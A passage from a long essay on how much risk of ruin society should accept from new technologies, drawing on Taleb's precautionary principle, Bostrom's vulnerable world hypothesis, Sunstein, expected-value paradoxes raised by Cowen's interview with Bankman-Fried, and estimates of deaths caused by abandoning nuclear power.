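Nine years before Alexander's essay, Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, had tried to draw such a line with Read and other colleagues in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). Under their version of the principle, nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the global environment until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and the action's proponents carry the burden of proof. They would apply the principle only where the harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, so it is narrower than the rules Max More attacked, though it sounds as strict. They leave everything else to ordinary risk management, in which people weigh costs against benefits.

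Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that small risks of ruin accumulate when people keep taking them. A person who accepts one such risk because it is small, and survives, has the same reason to accept the next. With a risk of one in ten thousand each time, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures, and the chance of survival is below 1 percent after 50,000. They conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as though it were inevitable.

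The objection's arithmetic is correct for a society that keeps taking the same risk. But if the hazard rate falls quickly enough, the total risk of ruin stays small, as in the example in the first section.

A second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and any probability of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. But this makes all risks of ruin equally bad. By this reasoning, cutting the chance of extinction from 50 percent to 1 percent would achieve nothing, because 1 percent of infinity is still infinite. Taleb and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, on the ground that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That record is reassuring only about natural risks, so they still have to decide which suspected risks from new technologies to take seriously.

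Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harms that can spread and that have fat tails, meaning that one event can dominate the total. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Body weight has thin tails because extreme cases are too rare and too mild to matter much to the sum, and no one weighs as much as ten average adults. Small amounts of nuclear power fall outside the principle because an accident does local damage of a kind that scientists have studied at length. Vaccination also falls outside it. Taleb and colleagues argue that genetically modified crops fall inside it because the crops cross with wild plants, nobody can recall them, and farmers have planted them nearly everywhere. By 2014 these crops made up almost 90 percent of the corn and 94 percent of the soybeans in the United States.

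Taleb and colleagues partly agree about nuclear power with Aaronson and Alexander, who both think that its opponents did great harm. But Taleb and colleagues would invoke the precautionary principle against nuclear power in large quantities, so the full-speed programme that Alexander wishes had happened might fail their test.

Their case against modified crops is less convincing. Evidence that a crop can spread does not show that it can end human life. The clearest mechanism they offer is that of the nineteenth-century potato famine, when disease destroyed a crop that people depended on. The famine was dreadful, but it did not bring ruin to humanity. They reply that the absence of observed harm proves little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the gun is safe. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that modified crops carry a risk of ruin.

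Taleb's group also refuses to weigh hunger against the risk of ruin, comparing the appeal to famine to urging someone to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. One of the crops in question is golden rice, which breeders modified to supply vitamin A to people who lack it. The group points out that there are other ways to supply the vitamin. But if those don't reach everyone, the people who go without are the kind of uncounted victims that More wanted regulators to remember.

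The group accepts much of what the advocates say about trial and error. In its view, progress came from tinkering in which mistakes stayed limited, and people can learn things from a local failure that they cannot learn from a global one. Jezos and bayeslord make a similar point about a hundred firms trying a hundred uses for an invention. The two sides disagree about how many modern technologies still allow failures to stay local.

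### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" and does not credit careful policy.

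Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody knew before the discovery that bombs would be hard to make, but they turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only states have managed to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have found the same thing. Even if governments had closed physics departments and confiscated glass, someone would still have blown up a city.

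Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He means a world with limited power to prevent crimes, no reliable way to solve global problems together, and a wide range of human motives, including those of a few people who would destroy everything if they could. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

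The urn is a better model than the coin in one way, because the colours of the balls are fixed before anyone draws them. People can keep drawing safely forever if the urn has no black ball, but they will eventually draw one if it is there. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the urn contains a black ball should therefore expect a 50 percent chance of eventual disaster under present conditions, rather than the near-certainty that repeated coin tosses would produce. How much the white balls drawn so far should lower that probability depends on the record of past technologies.

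A black ball also need not cause ruin. Bostrom counts a disaster as devastation if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Europe lost a larger share of its population to the Black Death and recovered. Bostrom set the threshold below ruin because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in government. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes, and only that version supports the objection from ruin.

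His history of nuclear testing is relevant to the objection from readers who thought Alexander's odds were far too high. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Other physicists calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a new bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield about 6 megatons, and certainly no more than 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the calculation about yield and not the one about the atmosphere.

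An estimated risk of one in a billion is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the real risk in those cases is 1 percent, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate. That is still far below even odds, but the possibility of such mistakes means that people should distrust very small risk estimates for technologies that create conditions nobody has seen before.

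Bostrom still does not support a general halt to invention. He considers it hardly realistic, and thinks it would do enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe in its own right, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He would rather slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. He admits that this makes no sense if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, so he suggests that the balls have textures that give some clue to their colour. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors who all reach in at once. When one of them withdraws out of caution, the others carry on. This makes Alexander's picture of a single gambler choosing his stake less realistic.

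The only general protection Bostrom can find is much stronger policing and global government. He describes a world in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, at a cost of perhaps 140 dollars per person a year. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, but warns readers not to conclude that they are minor. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the urn contains black balls of this kind but rejects surveillance as the answer. The worry is that a government able to watch everyone could become the permanent tyranny that Pethokoukis fears, so that protection against one kind of ruin would lead to another.

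### Refusing is also a bet

Anyone making these arguments has to answer an objection that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised long before the debate about AI. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers the strong version of the principle, which calls for regulation whenever an activity might threaten health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He objects that the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", not that it is too cautious. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, as Aaronson complained, and the principle forbids both. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives them guidance only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they wrongly believe that nature is benign.

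Some of Alexander's readers made the same point about AI. One wrote that refusing a technology altogether is the real 100 percent bet, since it makes sense only if the critics are certain to be right. That is an exaggeration, because a society that declines a technology this year can usually adopt it later but could not recover from extinction. Refusal also doesn't require certainty, since people reasonably refuse many things that would probably turn out well.

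Another reader gave the better example of a gambler on his last night in Las Vegas who needs 2,000 dollars for a plane ticket out of town. If he stays, gangsters will almost certainly kill him. He should stake everything he has, even at poor odds, because keeping his money won't save him. A civilisation would be in the same position if it faced probable destruction from some other cause and only the new technology could prevent it. Whether ours is in anything like that position depends on how large the other dangers are and how far the technology would reduce them, which a later section discusses.

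Taleb and colleagues call the charge of paralysis a fallacy. They say that people look both ways before crossing the road, and that a pedestrian's death does not spread to the rest of humanity. They also say Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. That distinction answers most of his examples. Coal and small-scale nuclear power can both do serious damage, but neither threatens ruin in the short run, so a rule reserved for ruin leaves a country free to compare them. But if both options could lead to ruin, even the restricted rule forbids both. Someone then has to compare the probabilities, which is impossible if the harms are infinite.

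Sunstein opposed only some forms of precaution. In 2003 he accepted the weak versions of the precautionary principle, which say only that governments need not wait for proof of harm before acting. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) defended two narrower principles. The first is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option", meaning that they accept some cost now so that they can prevent the harm later. The second is that they should take special precautions against the worst case when it is catastrophic.

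Suppose that a technology has a 95 percent chance of being worth 100 units and a 5 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of damage. Adopting it at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 units. Now suppose that society would lose 10 units by waiting but would learn whether the technology was safe. It would then have the option to adopt the technology only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 0.95 × 100 − 10, or 85 units. If society learned nothing by waiting, it would lose the 10 units and be no better able to decide. So someone who asks for a pause should be able to say what people will learn during it.

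Sunstein's companion article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), gives three reasons for special care about the worst case. People sometimes underestimate the expected harm from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions when the costs are immediate and the benefits distant. And sometimes nobody can assign reliable probabilities. The first two reasons should appeal even to someone who goes strictly by expected value, because they concern mistakes in calculating it and failures to act on it.

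### What survives of the objection

The objection is right that step 6 is missing a premise. Someone who argues for speed from the average outcome has to show that the losses will be survivable, or defend going by the average even when they aren't. But the Kelly formula does not transfer to civilisation, because a society cannot stake only part of its survival, and applied literally the formula would have ruled out vaccination. The mathematics also does not show that every series of risky technologies must end in ruin.

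The objection also holds as a limit on how much total risk a society can take. If people want at least a 90 percent chance of getting through a hundred separate adoptions, each can carry an average risk of ruin of about 0.1 percent. For a 99 percent chance, the average must fall to about 0.01 percent. A single technology with Aaronson's 2 percent risk would use up about a fifth of the total risk allowed under the first target and twice the total allowed under the second. Vaccination, on Alexander's figure, would use practically none of either. Such a limit distinguishes that technology from vaccination without assuming infinite harm. It also leaves room for a technology that lowers other risks, because the reduction lets society take more risk elsewhere.

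A society cannot reduce its stake, but it can often reduce its chance of losing, and the allowance shows by how much it must do so. This leaves open how large the allowance should be. Someone who maximises expected value would not accept a fixed allowance, because a large enough prize could justify using all of it on one technology.

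## The dispute over maximising expected value

In January 2022 Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried how much risk he would accept for a better average outcome. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. In the interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), he agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He also felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

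Bankman-Fried's one caveat was that the two Earths must be in universes that don't interact. Otherwise people might have colonised the other planet eventually, so a copy of the Earth would not double the value. Cowen let him assume this, but asked whether continuing to play would "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". Bankman-Fried replied that it would not necessarily do so, since he might also end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

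Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds the average is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 Earths, but the chance of having 1,024 Earths is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840, and otherwise none are left.

FTX collapsed ten months after the interview, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. At his sentencing in March 2024, the judge called him a man willing to flip a coin for the continued existence of life on Earth. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes the remark beside the passage from the interview. But the fraud doesn't show that Bankman-Fried gave Cowen the wrong answer, because someone can think that he was right about the imaginary game and that taking customers' money was a crime and a terrible bet.

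### The case for playing on

If value is proportional to the number of good lives, a second Earth is worth exactly as much as the first. Anyone who accepts this but declines the toss is making a mistake by their own standard, because they are choosing 1 Earth over an average of 1.02. People are used to preferring a sure thing because they are used to gambling with money, where a second million dollars usually buys less important things than the first. But eight billion people on another Earth would not enjoy their lives any less because eight billion people live on this one.

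The answer still sounds absurd to most people. A defender can reply that they have failed to imagine the prize. "Double" suggests a pay rise, but this prize must be as valuable as everyone now alive and everyone who might descend from them. Beckstead and Thomas are not defending Bankman-Fried, but in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) they allow that intuition may be unreliable about payoffs this large. They add that anyone who received such an offer in real life would wonder whether it was a trick or a hallucination. Readers who are told to ignore those suspicions may be unable to, and may end up rejecting a more realistic gamble than the one Cowen described.

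Better imagination won't solve the problem of when to stop. However many rounds a player has planned, one more raises the average, so if he can play for as long as he likes, he never reaches a round at which he should stop. But if he never stops, he loses everything with probability one. The unlimited game therefore has no best plan, and a series of choices that each raise the average leads to the worst possible result. The defender can reply that every real game ends, and that for any fixed number of rounds, playing them all gives the highest average. That is true, but it is odd that the player needs someone else to end the game.

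Bankman-Fried's caveat matters a great deal for technology, because inventions do not put copies of the Earth in separate universes. If humanity could last for millions of years, a technology that makes this century richer adds little to the total value, while extinction would remove nearly all of it. Somebody who maximises expected value and counts future lives may therefore want more caution than the average voter. On its own, the principle supports gambles with enormous prizes, and getting a good technology ten years sooner may not be a large enough prize.

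### Prizes that lose value as they grow

Cowen was referring to a gamble that the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713. In the modern version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. He receives 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected payment is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Somebody who goes by expected money should give up any sum to play, yet hardly anyone would pay much. (The infinity needs a casino with infinite funds. If the casino can pay only about a trillion dollars, the expected payment falls to about 41 dollars.)

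In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people care about the usefulness of money, and that an extra dollar is less useful the more they have. He measured usefulness by the logarithm of wealth and mentioned that the square root would also do. With the logarithm, the gamble is worth no more than a certain payment of 4 dollars to a player who has nothing else.

The same idea makes Cowen's toss easy to decline, because the odds are so close to even. The toss is worth taking only if the second Earth adds more than 96 percent as much value as the first (0.51 × 1.96 is just under 1). Anyone who thinks a copy is worth 5 percent less than the original should refuse.

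But Cowen could raise the prize. Suppose that value grows with the square root of the number of Earths, so that four Earths are worth twice as much as one. If a win quadruples the number of Earths, the average value rises by a factor of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 per round, and the player should keep playing, as Bankman-Fried would. The logarithm rules out any risk of extinction, even the tiny one Alexander imagined for vaccination. One remedy is to add 1 to the number of Earths before taking the logarithm, which gives extinction a value of zero. Cowen can then offer 3 Earths on the first toss, 15 on the second, 255 on the third and 65,535 on the fourth. Each win doubles the value, so the player should again keep playing until nothing is left.

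The mathematician Karl Menger made a similar argument in 1934 about the St. Petersburg gamble. In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) says that Menger overlooked a second infinity in his calculation and that his objection to Bernoulli's logarithm therefore fails. The tosses just described involve no infinities, so the argument based on them doesn't depend on who is right.

A person who maximises expected value can refuse every such offer only if they think that value has a ceiling and that the ceiling is low. If extinction counts as zero, refusing Cowen's 51 percent toss whatever the prize requires believing that the world, including its expected future, already has at least 51 percent of the greatest possible value. Refusing a 1 percent risk of extinction whatever the prize requires believing that it has at least 99 percent. That is hard to believe about a world with this much poverty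 and disease.

Beckstead and Thomas give other reasons to doubt a ceiling on value. Suppose 10 billion extra years of happy life bring someone very close to the ceiling, and that person must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A person who accepts the ceiling may have to choose the first gamble to avoid one second of misery, even though heads and tails are equally likely. They also argue that if wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be near the ceiling, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would then have only trivial value.

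### What a long run of bets can settle

The critics rely heavily on the fact that most runs of a ruinous gamble end badly, and the advocates argue similarly from the success of most runs of a favourable one. The economist Paul Samuelson distrusted both arguments. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he describes offering some lunch companions a coin bet that would win them 200 dollars or lose them 100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss of 100 dollars more than the gain of 200. But he said he would accept a hundred such bets, since the law of averages would then make him almost certain to come out ahead.

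He was right about the probability, since he needed only 34 wins in a hundred to come out ahead and his chance of getting them was above 99 percent. But Samuelson thought he was being inconsistent. Suppose the man would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 bets, he would refuse the last one. Knowing this, he would refuse the 99th too, and so on back to the first. If he wants the highest expected utility, meaning the average of how much he values each outcome, he should refuse all hundred. The near-certainty of a gain doesn't change this, because he could still lose as much as 10,000 dollars. Samuelson warned that the theorem applies only if the man would refuse the single bet throughout that range of wealth. If he would accept it once he was somewhat richer, he might reasonably accept a long series.

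Step 6 of the argument for speed, which says that gains outweigh losses over many adoptions, has the same form as the lunch companion's reply. Samuelson's criticism does not refute it, since a society may have good reason to favour each adoption on its own merits. But then those merits justify the policy, and repetition does not make a bad bet good.

The theorem also creates a problem for anyone who would take Cowen's toss once but is horrified by taking it ten times. If value is proportional to the number of Earths, the tenth toss, which risks 512 Earths to gain 512 more, is on the same terms as the first, which risks one to gain one. Anyone who accepts the first toss has no new reason to refuse the tenth, so a person who doesn't want to end up with only a 0.12 percent chance of survival should refuse at the start.

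Samuelson also considered a rule that both sides use informally: choose whatever will more probably leave you better off. He pointed out that it would favour a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars against a 49 percent chance of losing a million, a bet that few people could afford or would accept. The rule can also rank options in a circle. Suppose bet X has a 51 percent chance of winning 1 dollar and a 49 percent chance of losing 100, while bet Z has a 51 percent chance of losing 1 dollar and a 49 percent chance of winning 100. Under this rule, X beats doing nothing and doing nothing beats Z, but Z beats X because it turns out better about 74 percent of the time. So condemning series B requires comparing how bad ruin is with what the surviving runs gain, as well as showing that most runs end in ruin.

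Defenders of the Kelly rule sometimes point out that a gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up ahead of one who doesn't. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), Samuelson accepts this but denies that it is a reason to adopt the Kelly gambler's tastes. After 50 days in Alexander's casino, someone who stakes half his money each day is almost certain to be ahead of someone who stakes everything, but on average he ends with only about 70 million dollars, compared with 638 billion for the other. Whether staking everything is a bad choice depends on how much the gambler values a fortune that he will almost certainly not win. Ross (1999) observes that advocates of maximising growth are in effect judging every utility function except the logarithm to be irrational.

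*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) develops Paul Samuelson's criticism into a general theory. As a series of bets gets longer, an unusual share of wins becomes exponentially less likely, but its effect on wealth grows exponentially. A strategy's average value therefore comes to depend on one particular share of wins, or sometimes two, and for most ways of valuing wealth that share is not the typical one.

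For example, the gambler who stakes half his money typically wins 75 percent of his bets. If he values money in proportion to its amount, nearly all his expected value comes from runs in which he wins about 90 percent of them. If he is cautious enough to think that halving his wealth does twice the harm that doubling it does good, his expected utility depends on runs in which he wins about 50 percent. It depends on the typical runs only if his utility is the logarithm of his wealth. So a person who maximises expected utility may be planning for luck that will almost never happen, bad luck if he is cautious and good luck if he is bold. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people ought to decide this way. They mention that ruin can mean the extinction of a population, but their results are about policies with long horizons and do not support choosing by what usually happens.

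### Averages over time

Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, thinks economists made a mistake when they started averaging over possible outcomes. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters 2019) gives the example of a coin toss that adds 50 percent to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40 percent on tails. The average gain is 5 percent a toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a toss. After 100 tosses, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, median wealth is half of 1 percent of it, and about 14 percent of players are ahead.

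A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over a long time, for one person or system, equals its expected value. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. Peters objects that the expected value describes what people would get if they could pool their winnings with copies of themselves in parallel universes. Since they can't, he proposes that they maximise the rate at which their wealth grows over time. This is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of wealth when gains and losses are percentages of wealth, and to maximising average wealth when they are fixed sums. On this view, people may look timid or brave only because their circumstances differ.

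Neuroscientists in Copenhagen tried to test the idea. They gave people about 150 dollars and 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums, then repeated this with the same people and gambles for percentages of their wealth. Expected utility theory, as Peters interprets it, implies that a person's attitude to risk should be the same in both sets of gambles. Peters called the group's progress very promising. But an experiment of this kind can show only how people behave with a few hundred dollars, not how much extinction risk anyone ought to accept.

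Economists criticised Peters's work. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replied to his essay in the journal that had published it, and Peters answered. Wakker and Wang are connected with the Tinbergen Institute, whose announcement, *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020), says that Peters's work rests entirely on elementary mistakes. A mathematical economist's critique, *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), interprets the theory as a recommendation to maximise the growth rate, a rule Peters himself credits to Kelly.

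The complaint about parallel universes is the weakest part of Peters's case. A person can maximise expected utility without thinking that anyone will receive the average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from conditions on consistent choice. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Taking the average is a way to weigh possible outcomes when only one can happen, much as a doctor weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects for one patient who will take it once.

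The advice about the coin also depends on how much of a player's wealth is at risk. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, sides with the economists and says that somebody who has other money should take the bet with 100 dollars. Peters's own method leads to the same conclusion. A player who bets a quarter of his wealth on each toss typically grows richer by about 0.6 percent a toss. In the long run, the coin typically impoverishes only players who bet more than half their wealth every time. A technology that could end a society puts everything that society has at risk, so Peters's warning is useful to the critics, though Kelly had already given it.

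### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Attempts to avoid Bankman-Fried's answer face problems as the prize grows, and Beckstead and Thomas explain why. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each further exchange he offers multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

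There are three ways to judge these exchanges:

- A *reckless* theory ranks some tiny chance of a large enough finite prize above any sure thing, however good the sure thing and however tiny the chance.
- A *timid* theory allows someone, at some point, to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize because it comes with a very slight drop in probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory ranks A above B and B above C but does not rank A above C.

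Every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, then for any slight drop in probability, a large enough prize makes up for it. A long enough series of these drops leads from certainty to an arbitrarily small probability. If the theory's rankings are also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. This argument does not assume that anyone calculates expected values.

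Declining Cowen's toss is not timid in this sense, since 49 percent is not a slight drop in probability. But Alexander's rule against ever betting everything is timid if he applies it to small risks, and so is a fixed limit on total risk, whatever the prize. Many sensible people are probably timid by this definition, and Beckstead and Thomas try to show how much they give up as a result. They start with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A redesign of the rescue then saves ten times as many people, except that one success in a hundred becomes a partial failure that saves 999. Another redesign multiplies the main prize by ten again and cuts the partial failure to 998. Every change looks like a clear improvement, since it adds thousands of lives or more to a full success and gives up one life with a probability of one in a thousand. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9 percent chance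 of saving 10^1003 lives, and otherwise no one is saved. Anyone who thinks this is worse than the original gamble has to say which change was a mistake.

A natural compromise is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Alexander needs something like this to allow vaccination, and Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero for the same reason. The simplest version fails because any outcome becomes improbable if one describes it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version that ignores only unusually good or bad results, but it still behaves strangely near the cut-off. If the probability of creating 10^80 good lives is just below the cut-off, that chance can never be better than a chance just above the cut-off of creating one good life. Over a series of new technologies, a thousand risks that are each small enough to ignore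 may also add up to a risk that is too large to ignore.

Recklessness also leads to serious problems. Suppose you and a friend each have a St. Petersburg gamble that pays in units of value. Whatever finite amount your friend wins, you would prefer your own unplayed gamble to it, even though the two gambles were equally good before either was played. A reckless person must also prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite good, so anyone who can tell them a story about heaven has great power over them. Bankman-Fried admitted to Cowen that infinity was where "things get really wacky and weird". He thought the problem mattered and knew of nobody who had solved it.

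*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a philosopher's response to the paradox, argues that people may set the theory aside when the values become huge, since they managed without it for most of history. It is reasonable to refuse to risk the world on mathematics alone. But this response doesn't help anyone decide whether a risk of one in a thousand is acceptable, and governments have to make such decisions.

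### A gamble taken once

Suppose Cowen offers his game only once. Kelly's proof that one gambler eventually gets ahead of another is then irrelevant, as is Peters's average over time, because there are no later rounds. The chance of survival is 51 percent, far from the near-certain ruin of a long series, and the expected value is still 1.02 Earths. Most people would refuse anyway, and I suspect few of them would ask how many rounds there were, so they need a reason for refusing that applies to a single toss.

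One such reason is risk aversion in a stricter sense than diminishing value. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, even when measuring their value correctly. Someone who weights a 51 percent chance at 0.51 squared, or about 26 percent, would value Cowen's toss at only 0.52 Earths and refuse it. This argument doesn't depend on repeating the toss. The same person would accept a 51 percent chance of four Earths, however, because they would value it at 1.04. Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's theory is still reckless unless value has a ceiling.

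Another reason to refuse the toss is that winning and losing affect different people. If the toss goes badly, eight billion people die. If nobody plays, the inhabitants of the second Earth never exist, and it is hard to name anyone who has lost something. A person who thinks that creating a happy life matters less than saving one will value the second Earth at well below 96 percent of the first, the minimum needed to justify the toss. Philosophers have debated this distinction for decades, and a total utilitarian like Bankman-Fried rejects it. It is also a weaker objection to a technology that benefits people already alive, such as a cure for cancer.

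The third reason is consent. Samuelson's lunch companion was deciding whether to risk his own 100 dollars, but a player in Cowen's game stakes everyone else's life. Beckstead and Thomas deliberately consider cases in which no one's rights are at issue, and they do not claim that people must always choose the option with the best prospects. So a person can accept that the toss has the higher expected value and still deny that Bankman-Fried, or anyone, may take it on behalf of people who haven't agreed. At the sentencing, the judge made a similar complaint, that FTX customers' funds "were not his to use".

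Consent has limits as a guide to policy. Nobody asks the patients who will die waiting for a drug whether they agree to the delay, and nobody can ask future generations. If every affected person had a veto, governments could neither permit a risky technology nor forbid it. Lack of consent is a strong objection to a company or a billionaire deciding alone, but it is much less help to a public voting on the question, because either result will impose some risk on a minority.

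Anyone willing to play Cowen's game to the end must therefore hold that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives, that new lives count as much as existing ones, that the worst outcome deserves no extra weight, and that one person may risk the lives of others. Someone who rejects any one of these claims has enough reason to refuse the toss. Refusing every gamble with extinction, however small the risk and however large the prize, requires a stronger premise. Anyone who holds that premise must either accept timidity and its consequences or give up consistent rankings.

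Most advocates of faster technology do not need to take either extreme position. They can refuse Cowen's toss and still favour a technology with a large benefit and a very small chance of ruin, provided they can defend their estimates of both.

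## What the record of past technologies can show

Advocates of faster adoption usually estimate both the benefit and the chance of ruin from history. History is a reasonable guide to benefits and to harms that people lived through, although each side can find cases that suit it. It is a much poorer guide to the chance of ruin, because no technology has caused ruin yet.

### Deaths from too much caution

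Researchers have estimated how many more people would have died if caution had kept countries from using nuclear power, the technology Aaronson used as his warning. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, imagined that countries had burned fossil fuels instead of running reactors between 1971 and 2009, with coal replacing about 95 percent of the lost electricity and gas the rest. They then applied an estimate of the deaths that each source causes per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), mostly through air pollution: 28.67 for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. By this method, reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900.

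The true number of prevented deaths could be about four times higher or lower, because nobody knows exactly how deadly coal smoke is, and that also depends on the coal. If gas had replaced all the reactors, the total would be about a tenth as large. Critics led by Benjamin Sovacool accused Kharecha and Hansen of treating nuclear power as the only alternative to fossil fuels and of picking the worst estimates for coal. The two scientists denied both charges in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013).

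A more serious limit for Aaronson's purposes is that the 1.84 million are people saved by existing reactors, whereas his complaint is about reactors that were never built. By the same figures, a one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time and replaces coal prevents about 225 deaths a year. Estimating the activists' effect requires multiplying that rate by the number of reactors they stopped, which is disputed.

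American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for decades. Those who blame the electricity market point out that the slump began years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the oil shock of 1973, so utilities no longer needed the plants. High interest rates also hurt reactors more than other power stations, because most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. Those who blame the activists reply that lawsuits and changing safety rules lengthened construction, and that these delays made high interest rates so expensive. Each cause made the other worse, so the cancellations can't be neatly attributed to one or the other. Opponents clearly did stop the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which was complete and licensed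 but never sold power commercially, largely because state and county officials refused to cooperate on an evacuation plan.

Germany is a clearer case. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 Germans protested, and the government closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors almost at once. Two more had closed by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, attribute the closures to politics rather than any change in the reactors' economics. They used hourly data on power stations to train a model that predicts how much each one would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, and the total cost was about 12 billion dollars a year, far more than even the largest estimates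 of what Germany saved by reducing accident risk and waste storage.

These figures are less certain than they look. When the three economists used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, they estimated about half as many deaths. In the published version (Jarvis et al. 2022), they put the total cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 premature deaths in all. The economists' range still suggests that the phase-out's costs outweighed its benefits, yet more than 81 percent of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey.

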